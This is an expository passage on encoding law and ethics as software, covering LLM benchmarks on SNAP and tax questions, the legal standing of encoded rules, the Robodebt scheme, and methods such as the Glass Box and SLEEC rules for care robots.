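The models tested in spring 2026 already have successors. Organisations without a competing rule engine have since run tests on public benefits and tax, but none has repeated the spacecraft scenarios.

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests models on questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and grades their answers against criteria that SNAP policy experts validated. The models can search the web and ask follow-up questions. In the original study of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 68.1%. By 12 October, Claude Opus 5 had reached 76.93%. Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%, about ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

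These scores rate advice to claimants, so they don't measure how well a model applies a rule it is given. The June study traced many errors to unpublished local procedures, recent changes in the law, and questions that combine several rules. An encoding would help with combined rules. It would help with recent changes only if somebody kept it up to date, and it couldn't include local procedures that the office has never written down.

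One narrow test shows how much a better model can matter to a claimant. Guarino, in *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, asked whether someone with $10,000 in savings could get SNAP. Earlier models answered "probably not". The best models of 2025 accounted for the 37 states and the District of Columbia that had no asset limit, and answered that it depended on the state.

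In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* found that the leading models correctly calculated fewer than a third of its simplified federal tax returns. On Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a different test with 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.97% on calculations and 79.29% on applying tax rules to a set of facts. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, had nine models file returns. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 64.0% on the measure DAPLab uses for ranking. Its errors clustered in a few places, and it got the deduction for medical and dental costs wrong 5.2 times as often as it erred on average. An agency that knew this could send returns with those items to a person.

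Small differences between such scores deserve little weight, because the answer keys contain errors too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) corrected 27 of the 300 answers in a tax benchmark called RuleArena, enough to change a model's score by up to nine percentage points. The program that produced the answers had wrongly allowed one line of the tax form to be negative.

### Do stronger models make encoding unnecessary?

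There is a serious case for having language models apply rules directly instead of encoding the rules as programs first. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was making no mistakes on the spacecraft and insurance scenarios. Encodings also take a lot of work to write and maintain. According to *Law And Order* (2026), the 2024 program for the main US income tax form in OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, runs to 2,441 lines. A model can also read a doctor's letter, whereas a rules engine needs somebody to turn the letter into "yes" or "no" first.

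The improved models still make mistakes. Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios, and Opus 4.7 got two wrong. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at its "low" reasoning setting but missed one at the default setting, where it didn't deliberate. A council would therefore have to record the settings as well as the model's name. Stronger models also write better encodings, so they improve reviewed rules as well as direct decisions.

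The better argument for encoding is that a decision can be repeated and traced to the line that produced it, which would matter even if models never made mistakes on a benchmark. Suppose Costa appeals in September against a suspension from March. With a stored encoding, the appeal panel can run the March version on the March facts and see which line led to her suspension. If a hosted model was used instead, the provider may have changed or withdrawn it by September. Harrowmere could still repeat the decision if it kept its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, but it couldn't point to a line that produced the result.

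Amendments are also easier to control. The council can change one line, as with the definition of "homeless", and rerun the stored cases. A new sentence in a prompt may change the outcome of cases it wasn't meant to affect, as the 20 false approvals showed. Councillors can also read and dispute a definition before it affects anybody, whereas they can see how a model interprets "medical advice" only as it makes decisions.

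These advantages depend on somebody reviewing the rules and on the facts being right. For a short rule that decides many similar cases, such as paragraph 6.2, reviewed rules still seem the better choice. A strong model can draft the encoding and suggest which facts to enter from each file. It can also decide each case separately as a second opinion, and any disagreement goes to a caseworker. If the file records "no" for medical advice but the model has found an email from Costa's physiotherapist, the two answers will differ, and a caseworker will open the email before the council suspends her.

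## The legal standing of an encoded rule

When the appeal panel reruns Costa's suspension, it can find the line of code that decided her case. Suppose the March version accepted advice only from doctors, but paragraph 6.2 just says "medical advice". Costa will argue that the code is wrong, and whether she can win depends on the code's legal standing.

### Law, official aid or one party's reading

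People who encode law take three positions on the legal standing of an encoded rule. *Enacted code* is itself the law, because a legislature has passed it. An *official aid* is code that a public body publishes alongside the legal text, and the text prevails if they differ. Any other encoding is *one party's reading* of the law, however careful. Harrowmere's software and the DAPRECO formulas for the GDPR both belong to this last group.

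| Standing | Who corrects an error | What a citizen may rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted code | The legislature, by amending the code | The code |
| Official aid | The public body that published it, or a court by ruling on the text | The text, and the code only if a law protects people who followed it |
| One party's reading | Whoever wrote it, sometimes only after losing an appeal | The text |

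If the doctors-only line were enacted code, Costa would lose, because there would be no other wording to appeal to. She could at least have run the code beforehand to see how the rule applied to her. But legislators would have to vote on a program that few of them can read, and judges would have to interpret it. The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021) summarises a report by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, who warned that enacting legislation in code would endanger the country's constitutional arrangements. They still wanted drafters to code two laws then under review, on resource management and internet filtering.

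The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, favours coded rules as official aids. *Eiger*, a 2022 paper on executable regulation, quotes the OECD's description of such rules and places them "alongside the existing natural language counterpart".

People who rely on an official aid can be harmed by its errors. Suppose a charity uses a government questionnaire to check whether its raffle is legal, and the questionnaire wrongly approves it. Since the text of the law prevails, the raffle was illegal, and the charity bears the consequences of the government's mistake unless some law protects people who followed the official code. A government that wants the public to use its code should probably enact that protection first.

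The accuracy of an encoded rule does not affect its legal standing. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) imagine a future in which a parliament attaches code to each provision of a statute. They write that even then, the code would have only the authority the statute gave it.

### Where government programmes stand in 2026

None of the main government programmes has made code the law. New Zealand's Better Rules programme began in 2018. Its first report (Digital.govt.nz) argued that governments had designed their rule-making for a world without computers, and that what agencies did could therefore differ from what a policy intended. *Legislation as Code*, by the government's Service Innovation Lab, describes the Lab's early encodings, which helped new parents and homeowners on low incomes find out what financial help they could get. The country's latest reform, the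 Legislation Amendment Act 2026, concerns legal text. Its aims include putting more secondary legislation online and giving the public a single point of access to it, according to its policy statement (New Zealand Legislation, 2025).

Blycha and colleagues report that Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018. Drafters must write rules that agencies can administer digitally, but the requirement does not give any program legal standing.

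In 2020, the Australian state of New South Wales encoded its Community Gaming Regulation, which covers activities such as charity raffles. iTnews' *NSW govt makes its first regulation machine-readable* reports that the code ran on OpenFisca, an open-source rules engine, and was first used in a questionnaire on the state's Fair Trading website. The example of the charity with the illegal raffle could therefore occur in practice. Six years later, Blycha and colleagues still cite this regulation as the state's example.

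French encodings of the law differ in their legal standing. The public finances directorate encoded the tax code as a program and, according to *Eiger*, published parts of the program so that people could see how the calculation works. Taxpayers can check those parts for mistakes, but the written text is still the law. The family benefits program that researchers wrote in Catala is only their interpretation of the law, yet it exposed an error in OpenFisca's version of the same law. The researchers couldn't access the official program for housing benefits, so they couldn't compare it with the law line by line.

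Australia's federal government has gone furthest in making the tools generally available. GovCMS, its shared platform for agency websites, ran a programme with 13 agencies that produced 16 prototypes in 18 months, according to GovCMS's *Rules as Code (RaC)*. The prototypes include an eligibility checker for hearing services and a tool that tells tobacco importers whether they need a permit. The Rules as Code service went into production on 27 August 2026, according to The Drop Times' *GovCMS Makes Rules as Code Available in Production* (2026). Its first live use is to tell agencies whether they can join GovCMS.

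According to the platform's promotional page, citizens and businesses will get "the same authoritative answer" wherever they ask. If a website and a chatbot shared one encoding, their answers would be consistent but not legally authoritative, so somebody who received a wrong answer would still need to argue from the statute.

The most ambitious plan comes from SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, which wants the state to publish norms both as text and as "official legal code". SPRIND's *Law as Code* proposes that the state authorise a model of each law's conditions, exceptions and consequences for courts, agencies, businesses and citizens to use. SPRIND says this would neither change the law nor decide individual cases, which makes the model an official aid. But it also wants the state to determine "with binding effect" how computers understand and apply the law.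 The model would still be an aid if it bound agencies but not courts. If it bound courts as well, it would come close to enacted code, and a statute would have to settle what happens when the code and the text disagree.

Matthias Schmid, who works on the plan at the federal digital ministry, treats the text of the law as central. In a talk in Saarbrücken, *Digitale Normen*, Schmid (2025) said that people can't argue about law without text. In *Law as Code*, Schmid (2026) again describes the code as existing in parallel with the natural-language version. The ministry next plans to train the officials who draft laws and to run pilot projects with *Rulemapping*, a method that draws a provision as a tree of conditions that both people and software can read. In June 2026 it advertised for up to three software suppliers (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, *Rahmenvereinbarung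 über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen*, 2026). The contract has a ceiling of €4 million and may run for four years, with a possible extension of up to one more.

These programmes mostly encode rules about eligibility, payments and permits. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) observes that the code then available concentrated on legislation that works like arithmetic. Blycha and colleagues find a similar pattern in 2026, and most of the work is still in pilots.

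### Court rulings that appear in no statute

In India, a Mint columnist and partner at the law firm Trilegal has proposed, with Manish Sabharwal, a single official repository of every legal instrument that binds people, marked up for computers. The columnist admits that it would miss an important source of law.

In the 1997 Vishaka case, the Supreme Court of India laid down guidelines on sexual harassment at work that bound every employer in the country. Parliament didn't pass a statute on the subject until 2013, so for 16 years these duties existed only in the judgment. If an employer in 2005 had used a program containing every Indian statute and regulation, the program would have found no rule requiring the employer to follow the guidelines and, using negation as failure, concluded that there was no such duty.

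The gap also exists when there is a statute. A court may narrow a provision or find an extra requirement in it, which changes people's obligations without changing the text. Official registers don't solve this. Australia's federal register, for example, lets software fetch legislation as it stood on a given date, but the wording will be the same before and after a court rules on its meaning.

Blycha and colleagues point out that a legal record needs two dates: the date on which a provision applied to someone's act, and the date that identifies which version of the law the evaluator used. If Harrowmere suspends Costa in March and a court rejects the council's reading of the rule in October, the panel may have to apply the court's reading to what happened in March. A log that records only "version 7" would let the panel reproduce the old decision but not determine whether it still stands.

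Compliance companies currently employ people to enter court rulings by hand, according to a columnist in Mint. He hopes language models will eventually do this, but thinks they are still too inconsistent. Until they can, an official encoding needs staff who follow the courts as well as parliament.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage an agency can do when it treats its own reading of the law as the law itself. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains that the scheme was an attempt to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services already compared tax records with benefit records, which turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but staff could investigate only about 20,000 of them. Robodebt replaced most of the investigation with a calculation.

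The calculation was called *income averaging*. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figure covered the whole year. Unless the person supplied better evidence, the department divided the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights.

Leah, an invented claimant, earned $26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then lost her job. From January to June she earned nothing, reported this correctly and received a benefit. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight:

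| Each fortnight, January to June | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment comes to $5,850. Leah receives a demand for that sum, although she owes nothing.

Averaging would have been harmless for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote a report for the later inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't earn so steadily. Students were especially badly affected because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford warned about the method in 2017, when he thought the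 department couldn't possibly be using it.

The method lacked a legal basis because an annual average doesn't show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight and so couldn't establish that a debt existed. The department still demanded payment unless recipients disproved the debt, sometimes for years so far back that the tax office no longer expected people to have kept their records.

An encoder working from the legislation would have met the problem immediately:

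```
needed      income(x, fortnight)
available   income(x, year)
assumed     income(x, fortnight)  =  income(x, year) / 26
```

The last line has no source in the legislation. A fixed-rule program that could not find `income(x, fortnight)` should have escalated the case, as Harrowmere's program does when a Part 7 finding is missing. Robodebt's software divided correctly, and testing it against the department's own specification would not have revealed the fault.

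Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the Robodebt scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt while the department kept calculating everyone else's in the same way. The government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, when it agreed to Federal Court orders in a case about one such debt. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

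The royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, ran from August 2022 to July 2023. The New Daily (2023) reports that it sat for 303 hours, heard 115 witnesses and received 1,099 submissions. Witnesses said officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Mothers testified about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage quoted by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

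The department had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily reports that the department recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people and that the 2020 settlement was $1.2 billion.

In Robodebt, averaging was one party's reading of the law, but the department enforced it as if the calculation itself created the debt. This mistake about legal standing doesn't fully explain what happened, since officials had received warnings and kept going.

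A later Australian failure began in 2022, when Parliament required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling their income support. Nobody updated the software. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports the Commonwealth Ombudsman's finding that the system unlawfully cancelled payments for 9,642 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The agencies' own quality checks missed the problem for over two years. Checks that compare a program's output with its specification will miss a change in the law, because the specification is out of date too.

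### What Australia has enacted and proposed

Australian statutes can give a computer's output legal effect without making its code law. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 pieces of primary legislation with provisions that authorise automated decisions (*Use of automated decision making by government*, 2024). Such a provision typically treats the computer's decision as the responsible official's own, but the decision can still be unlawful if the program misapplies the Act.

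The royal commission had criticised this piecemeal approach and recommended a consistent legal framework. The department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By 5 November the government had not said when a draft would appear, as Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports.

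Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026 that would require agencies to tell people when they have automated a decision and to explain it. According to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the bill would also let people override the computer's decisions and would strengthen oversight of the systems themselves. It was still before the House of Representatives in November, and the government seems unlikely to support it. Oversight of systems may be its most useful part, because Robodebt's victims already had a right to appeal individual decisions, and winning those appeals didn't stop the scheme.

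A citizen can't dispute an encoded rule without knowing that it exists. A law already passed will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to be open about certain automated decisions from 10 December 2026, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026). IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the information regulator examined 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

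Australia hasn't settled which decisions it should automate. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns officials that Senate committees will look for provisions that automate discretionary or evaluative decisions, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. The committees will also ask whether a program would apply fixed criteria where the law requires a decision on each case's merits. Yet a 2026 bill on disability insurance would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including exercising a discretion. Enacting that power would remove one ground for calling the automated decision unlawful, but it wouldn't give the program a way to weigh circumstances its designers hadn't foreseen.

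### Code that acts before anyone can argue

Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who led the COHUBICOL project, objects even to accurate encodings of law. With written law, someone reads a rule, decides what it means and then acts, and others can dispute the reading. What she calls *code-driven law* combines these steps. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) describes how rules built into software take effect in advance, without waiting for courts or police, which makes them very hard to break. They are also more specific and less flexible than the provisions they represent. A person may still have the right to go to court but be less able to use it.

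Costa can send in her physiotherapist's email before the suspension starts if the council writes to her that it intends to suspend her. But if the software leaves her off the next list without notice, she may not find out there was anything to dispute until the flat has gone to somebody else.

Laurence Diver, another legal scholar, argues that designers have to make a rule legitimate while they are designing it. As *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) summarises his work, code can control behaviour more directly than law does, its effects need not be compatible with the law, and there is little scope to reinterpret it once it is running. A court can read an old statute in a new way without altering its wording, but a program keeps applying the old meaning until a programmer changes it.

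The force of these objections depends on what the code can do by itself. Harrowmere's check on Ms Reid only holds back a list until a caseworker has looked at it, so there is still time to argue. Robodebt sent demands for money, and debt collectors followed. Its history supports Hildebrandt's point that a right of appeal can remain in law but lose much of its value. It supports Diver's point less well, because the department could have changed the calculation at any time after the tribunals' rulings, and the obstacle was the people in charge rather than the code.

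Supporters of encoding reply that it can expose a bad rule before the rule binds anyone. Schmid argues that encoders now lose some of a law's logic when they reconstruct it from the finished text, whereas drafters could work out the text and the logic together. The New Zealand researchers similarly argue in Scoop's *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future* that if governments build their models in the open, outsiders can check whether a system is lawful before anyone uses it.

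Drafters could find gaps in a bill by encoding it before it passes. Sergot and colleagues encoded the British Nationality Act after Parliament had passed it, and found that it did not settle what happens to an abandoned infant whose parents turn up later. Had the drafters tried to encode that section in 1981, they could have asked ministers what should happen to the child and written the answer into the bill.

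This reply partly accepts Diver's argument, since it moves the scrutiny to the design stage, where he wants it. It works better for missing cases and contradictory conditions, which a program can reveal, than for doubts about meaning. *Comments on OECD Rules as Code* notes that such doubts can come from events after an Act has passed and from the circumstances of a particular case, and that careful drafting can reduce but never remove them. A test in 1981, for example, could not have included a court ruling from 1997. Even an encoding written alongside the bill should therefore remain an official aid, so that a court can depart from it without waiting for parliament to amend the code.

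## Turning ethical principles into testable requirements

A reviewer can show that an encoding of a statute is wrong by comparing it with the text, and a court can settle what the text means. UNESCO, the OECD and many others publish lists of ethical principles, but no list has authority over the rest, and no court decides what "dignity" requires of a robot. Several principles also usually apply at once. A care robot that respects a patient's wish to be left alone may fail to protect her from harm, and the lists don't establish which matters more. An organisation that wants to test a system against a principle therefore has to define for itself what the principle requires and decide which principle takes priority when they conflict.

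### From a value to a test

In 2013 Ibo van de Poel proposed a tool for this, the *values hierarchy*. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) describes its three levels. A *value*, such as privacy, is general. A *norm* states what respecting that value means in a particular setting. A *design requirement* is specific enough to build and test. An engineer can also start from an existing requirement and ask what purpose it serves, which may uncover a value that nobody had written down.

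In van de Poel's example of hen housing, the value is animal welfare, and one norm is that each hen should have enough living space. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's report on one of his lectures, lists requirements that include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, about three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. An audience member asked whether a designer who cares about welfare should be designing a battery cage at all, and van de Poel acknowledged that his approach doesn't cover that question. Meeting every requirement therefore doesn't establish that a cage should be built.

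The lecture report also objects that the three levels leave out a step, because people disagree about what a value means before they disagree about norms. Van de Poel's own discussion of privacy illustrates this. On one conception, privacy is secrecy, so a health app should collect little data and delete it early. On another, it is control, so the app must let users choose who sees what and change their minds. On a third, *contextual integrity*, information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. For example, most people would show a medical record to a doctor but not to an employer.

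Harrowmere needs such a choice for the medical evidence that applicants send when they refuse a flat. Its hierarchy, with the extra level, might be:

| Level | Choice | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Applicants send the council details of their health |
| Conception | Contextual integrity | Secrecy would mean deleting evidence early, and an appeal panel may need it |
| Norm | Only staff who decide on medical evidence may read it | Officers who match people to flats need only the result |
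| Requirement | The software opens the evidence only for accounts assigned to that case or its appeal, and logs every attempt | Managers wanted general access but could name no task that required it |

The requirement can be tested by having an officer with no role in Costa's case try to open her physiotherapist's email. The software must refuse and log the attempt. Passing the test doesn't prove that the council respects her privacy, since an authorised caseworker could still discuss the email where others can hear.

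Each row reflects a decision that could have been made differently, so the last column records the reason for it. A later programmer who finds the access rule inconvenient needs that reason to tell whether the rule protects anything, and Costa can challenge the reason as well as the rule.

The second row also resolves a conflict between two values, privacy and a fair appeal. Van de Poel lists four ways to handle such conflicts. Designers can score the options on a common scale, set a minimum for each value, specify one of the values differently, or invent something that avoids the conflict. Harrowmere specified privacy differently. It could instead have set minimums, for example by keeping evidence until the appeal deadline passes and then deleting it.

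### The Glass Box method

An access rule governs ordinary software, which programmers can inspect. For models that nobody can inspect, *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a two-stage method that tests only inputs and outputs.

In the *interpretation stage*, people translate a value into norms for a stated context, then translate those norms into requirements on inputs and outputs. Constitutive rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C" link the norms to the value. For a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages, one such rule might be that asking customers only for information they already give the tax agency counts as respecting their privacy.

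In the *observation stage*, a monitor or a simulation checks those requirements. To check the privacy norm, it compares the model's input data with the list of permitted data. Fairness between the bank and the customer might mean that the bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income. To check this, a monitor needs only the payment, the income and the decision. If the bank refuses a mortgage with payments of $1,200 a month to a customer who earns $4,050 a month, the monitor reports a violation, because the payments are 29.6% of income. If the customer earns $3,900, either decision is acceptable, since the norm only forbids refusals below 30%.

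The two values can conflict. A couple might be able to afford the payments now but be expecting a child and planning to work part-time, which would cut their income by a quarter and raise the payments from 29% of their income to about 39%. The bank would like to know this, but the privacy norm lets the couple keep it to themselves. Aler Tubella and colleagues claim only that the method makes this compromise explicit, not that the compromise is the best one.

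Norms for the same value can clash too. Fairness between customers might mean that people in the same five-year age bracket should get the same decision if their incomes differ by no more than $100 a month and their loans by no more than $5,000. Suppose several customers of the same age want the same $1,200-a-month loan and earn $4,050, $3,960, $3,870 and so on down. The 30% norm requires the bank to approve the first. The second earns only $90 less, so the fairness norm requires the bank to approve her as well, then the third, and so on down the list. If the bank followed both norms literally, it could have to lend to people who can't afford the payments. Fixed income bands would prevent this, but then two customers whose incomes differ by a dollar could get different decisions.

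Aler Tubella and colleagues offer their figures only as illustrations, and they identify other difficulties. A norm that caps the mortgage rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate works in ordinary times, but if the central bank's rate falls to zero, the mortgage lender has to lend without interest. Comparing every decision with all earlier ones would test fairness more literally, but it would be far too slow. The 2019 paper sketches the method without implementing it and leaves a formal language for the requirements to later work.

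### SLEEC rules

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a process for turning ethical principles into *SLEEC rules* (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) for robots. Ethicists, lawyers, carers, engineers and users first agree on the relevant principles. For each principle, they look for a proxy that the robot can detect or act on. For respect for autonomy, the proxy could be a patient's assent. They then write a simple rule, ask which principles it might undermine, and add an exception where needed. The exception may itself undermine a principle, so they check the revised rule again.

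Their example is a robot that helps people dress at home. The group begins with a rule that respects autonomy and ends with an exception chain:

```
when     the user asks for open curtains   =>  open them
unless   the user is undressed             =>  keep them closed, say why
unless   the user is highly distressed     =>  open them
```

The first exception protects privacy but limits autonomy. But a refusal might badly upset the user, so the second exception gives up privacy to prevent psychological harm. Townsend and colleagues record these gains and losses beside each line, much like the reasons in Harrowmere's table.

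Even the word "unless" has to be formalized carefully. In some earlier formal versions, it means "or", so the first two lines become "the curtains are open or the user is undressed". A robot that opens the curtains while the user is undressed satisfies that sentence, because both halves are true. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that treating "unless" as "or" also becomes logically inconsistent when exceptions are stacked, and instead gives each condition in the chain its own action.

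### Finding rules that clash

A similar chain for a care robot would be: call for help when a patient falls, unless the patient refuses, unless life is at risk. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, work through a rule much like this for ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. In simplified notation, two of its rules began as:

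```
R2   smoke alarm        =>  call within 2 minutes
R3   person on floor    =>  call within 4 minutes
       unless no assent =>  no call for 4 minutes
```

Each rule looks sensible alone, but two checking methods found one case where the rules demand opposite things and another where they prevent something essential.

The first method compares rules in pairs. It translates them into a notation in which each tick of a clock is an event, and a model checker then searches the possible sequences of events for one in which the robot can't obey both rules. Suppose that a patient falls and refuses help, and that the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. R2 requires a call by minute three, but R3 forbids one until minute four. Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute. Even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, R2 then leaves the robot a further minute in which to call. (Their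 discussion gives the original ban as three minutes and their rule gives four, but the rules clash either way.)

The second method, LEGOS, translates the whole set of rules into logic and checks it against a list of behaviour the system must avoid and a list of things it must remain able to do. The second list includes calling help for an unconscious person. R3 prevents this because somebody who can't answer hasn't assented. The rule treats silence as refusal, much as the first encoding of the Nationality Act treated an infant's unknown parents as unqualified. The revised ban applies only if the patient is responsive and doesn't assent. The robot therefore needs a new way to check for a response, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anybody replies.

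| After a fall, the patient | R3 | Revised R3 |
|---|---|---|
| accepts help | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| says no | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
| doesn't respond | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| says no, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later | conflict with R2 | call within 2 minutes of the alarm |
| says no while bleeding heavily | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |

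The last row is still unresolved. The exception "unless life is at risk" would require a call, but the robot can sense only smoke and silence, not risk to life. A better sensor wouldn't settle the matter, because some people think a capable adult may refuse help even when their life is at risk. Neither method detects a fault here, because the rules are consistent and nobody put heavy bleeding on the lists.

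Calinescu and colleagues also describe the finished safeguard as blocking the call unless the patient assents or a more urgent rule applies. This summary omits the condition about the patient's responsiveness. The omission is probably just loose wording, but a safeguard programmed from the summary would again block the call when a patient is unconscious and cannot assent.

Another check compares the robot's design with its rules. In one design, the robot finishes its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker found a sequence in which the patient falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot doesn't call until five minutes later, one minute more than R3 allows. The engineers can fix this without consulting anyone about ethics.

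Other clashes have no technical fix. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example in which one rule requires the system to notify a caregiver and another blocks the notification, reflecting a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting the user's autonomy and privacy. Software can show the group the exact situation in which the two rules conflict, but the group has to decide which rule takes priority.

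### How well the checking works

The published evidence is mostly about whether the tools run and whether people can use them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows that SLEEC rules translate into classical logic, so standard software can check them for consistency and work out what a robot must do given what it has observed. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) combines four earlier components that researchers had tried on nine case studies, and tests a new interface with four people from different disciplines.

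A formal checker's output is hard to read. For a conflict between two rules on falls, it might print the fall, a low emergency level and a row of clock ticks. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) gave this output to a language model along with the rules and a description of the robot. The model describes the situation in plain English, names the conflicting rules and suggests two fixes. The checker still finds the conflicts, so the model can't add or remove any, but it can explain them badly.

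Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool. Each had 25 minutes to repair a set of rules with four planted faults. One group started with the ALMI robot and the other with a forest-monitoring drone, and both groups used the language model. They then swapped and worked without the model.

| | Faults fixed | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, with language model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
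| Drone, with language model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| Robot, by hand | 2 of 4 | ran out | 6 |
| Drone, by hand | 2 of 4 | ran out | 8 |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report that both the time and the number of attempts fell by 63%. These figures must be per fault fixed, since total attempts fell only from 14 to ten. The result is encouraging but tentative, because the study had only two groups. The groups worked by hand in the second round, when practice should have helped them, although tiredness may have hurt them.

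The study also measured whether the conflicts disappeared, not whether the new rules were good. The tool can suggest removing a rule, which always removes that rule's conflicts, so the checker would report success even if a group deleted the patient's right to refuse help.

Language models can also help before requirements are checked. A checker treats the names of a robot's abilities as labels without meaning, so it can't infer that a sleeping patient is unable to assent. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) used language models to identify such relationships in meaning, which makes the analysis more accurate, according to Kleijwegt and colleagues. In 2026, Calinescu and colleagues still listed the main step, turning an abstract principle into a concrete rule, as an unsolved problem.

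### Can ethics be codified?

Many philosophers doubt that any amount of checking could turn ethics into a program. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Whether an act is right can depend on any feature of the situation.
2. No finite list of rules covers every combination of features, because any exception may need a further exception.
3. A program written from rules contains a finite list of them.
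4. So no such program can always determine which act is right.

The third step is plainly true, and most of the argument is about the second. Townsend and colleagues cite Alan Turing, who thought it impossible to write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They also cite the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could even formulate a fully qualified moral rule, let alone learn it. In care ethics, Joan Tronto goes further, arguing that general principles are too broad to justify particular acts of care. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* tries to reconcile her view with the need to program robots.

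Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend the opposite view, that a finite set of finite principles can express ethical understanding. A principle can cover its exceptions without listing them, for example "keep your promises unless one of the relevant defeating reasons is present". That principle may well be true, but a robot can't test for "a relevant defeating reason" until somebody lists the reasons, so the engineer has the same problem whichever view is right.

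Townsend and colleagues accept that the list of exceptions is never complete. They reply that a SLEEC rule states what the people who drew it up think should happen in a particular context, and doesn't try to capture a whole principle. Rules about privacy, they say, put certain key features of it into practice and may leave out much of what respect for privacy involves. People can agree on such a rule without agreeing on the value behind it, which Van de Poel compares to what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. One person may want the curtains closed for religious modesty and another for privacy, and both can accept the same rule.

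This answers the argument well, because the argument's conclusion concerns programs that are always right, and nobody claims to have written one. But it leaves the rules with no authority over cases the group didn't consider. Townsend and colleagues advise stopping when further refinement would add no confidence, which depends on what the group can imagine. Suppose a new medicine leaves a user confused, and she asks the robot to open the curtains while she is undressed and in distress. The robot opens them, and an hour later she is mortified. It did not escalate because the rule covered undressed and distressed users, and nobody had given it a way to detect confusion.

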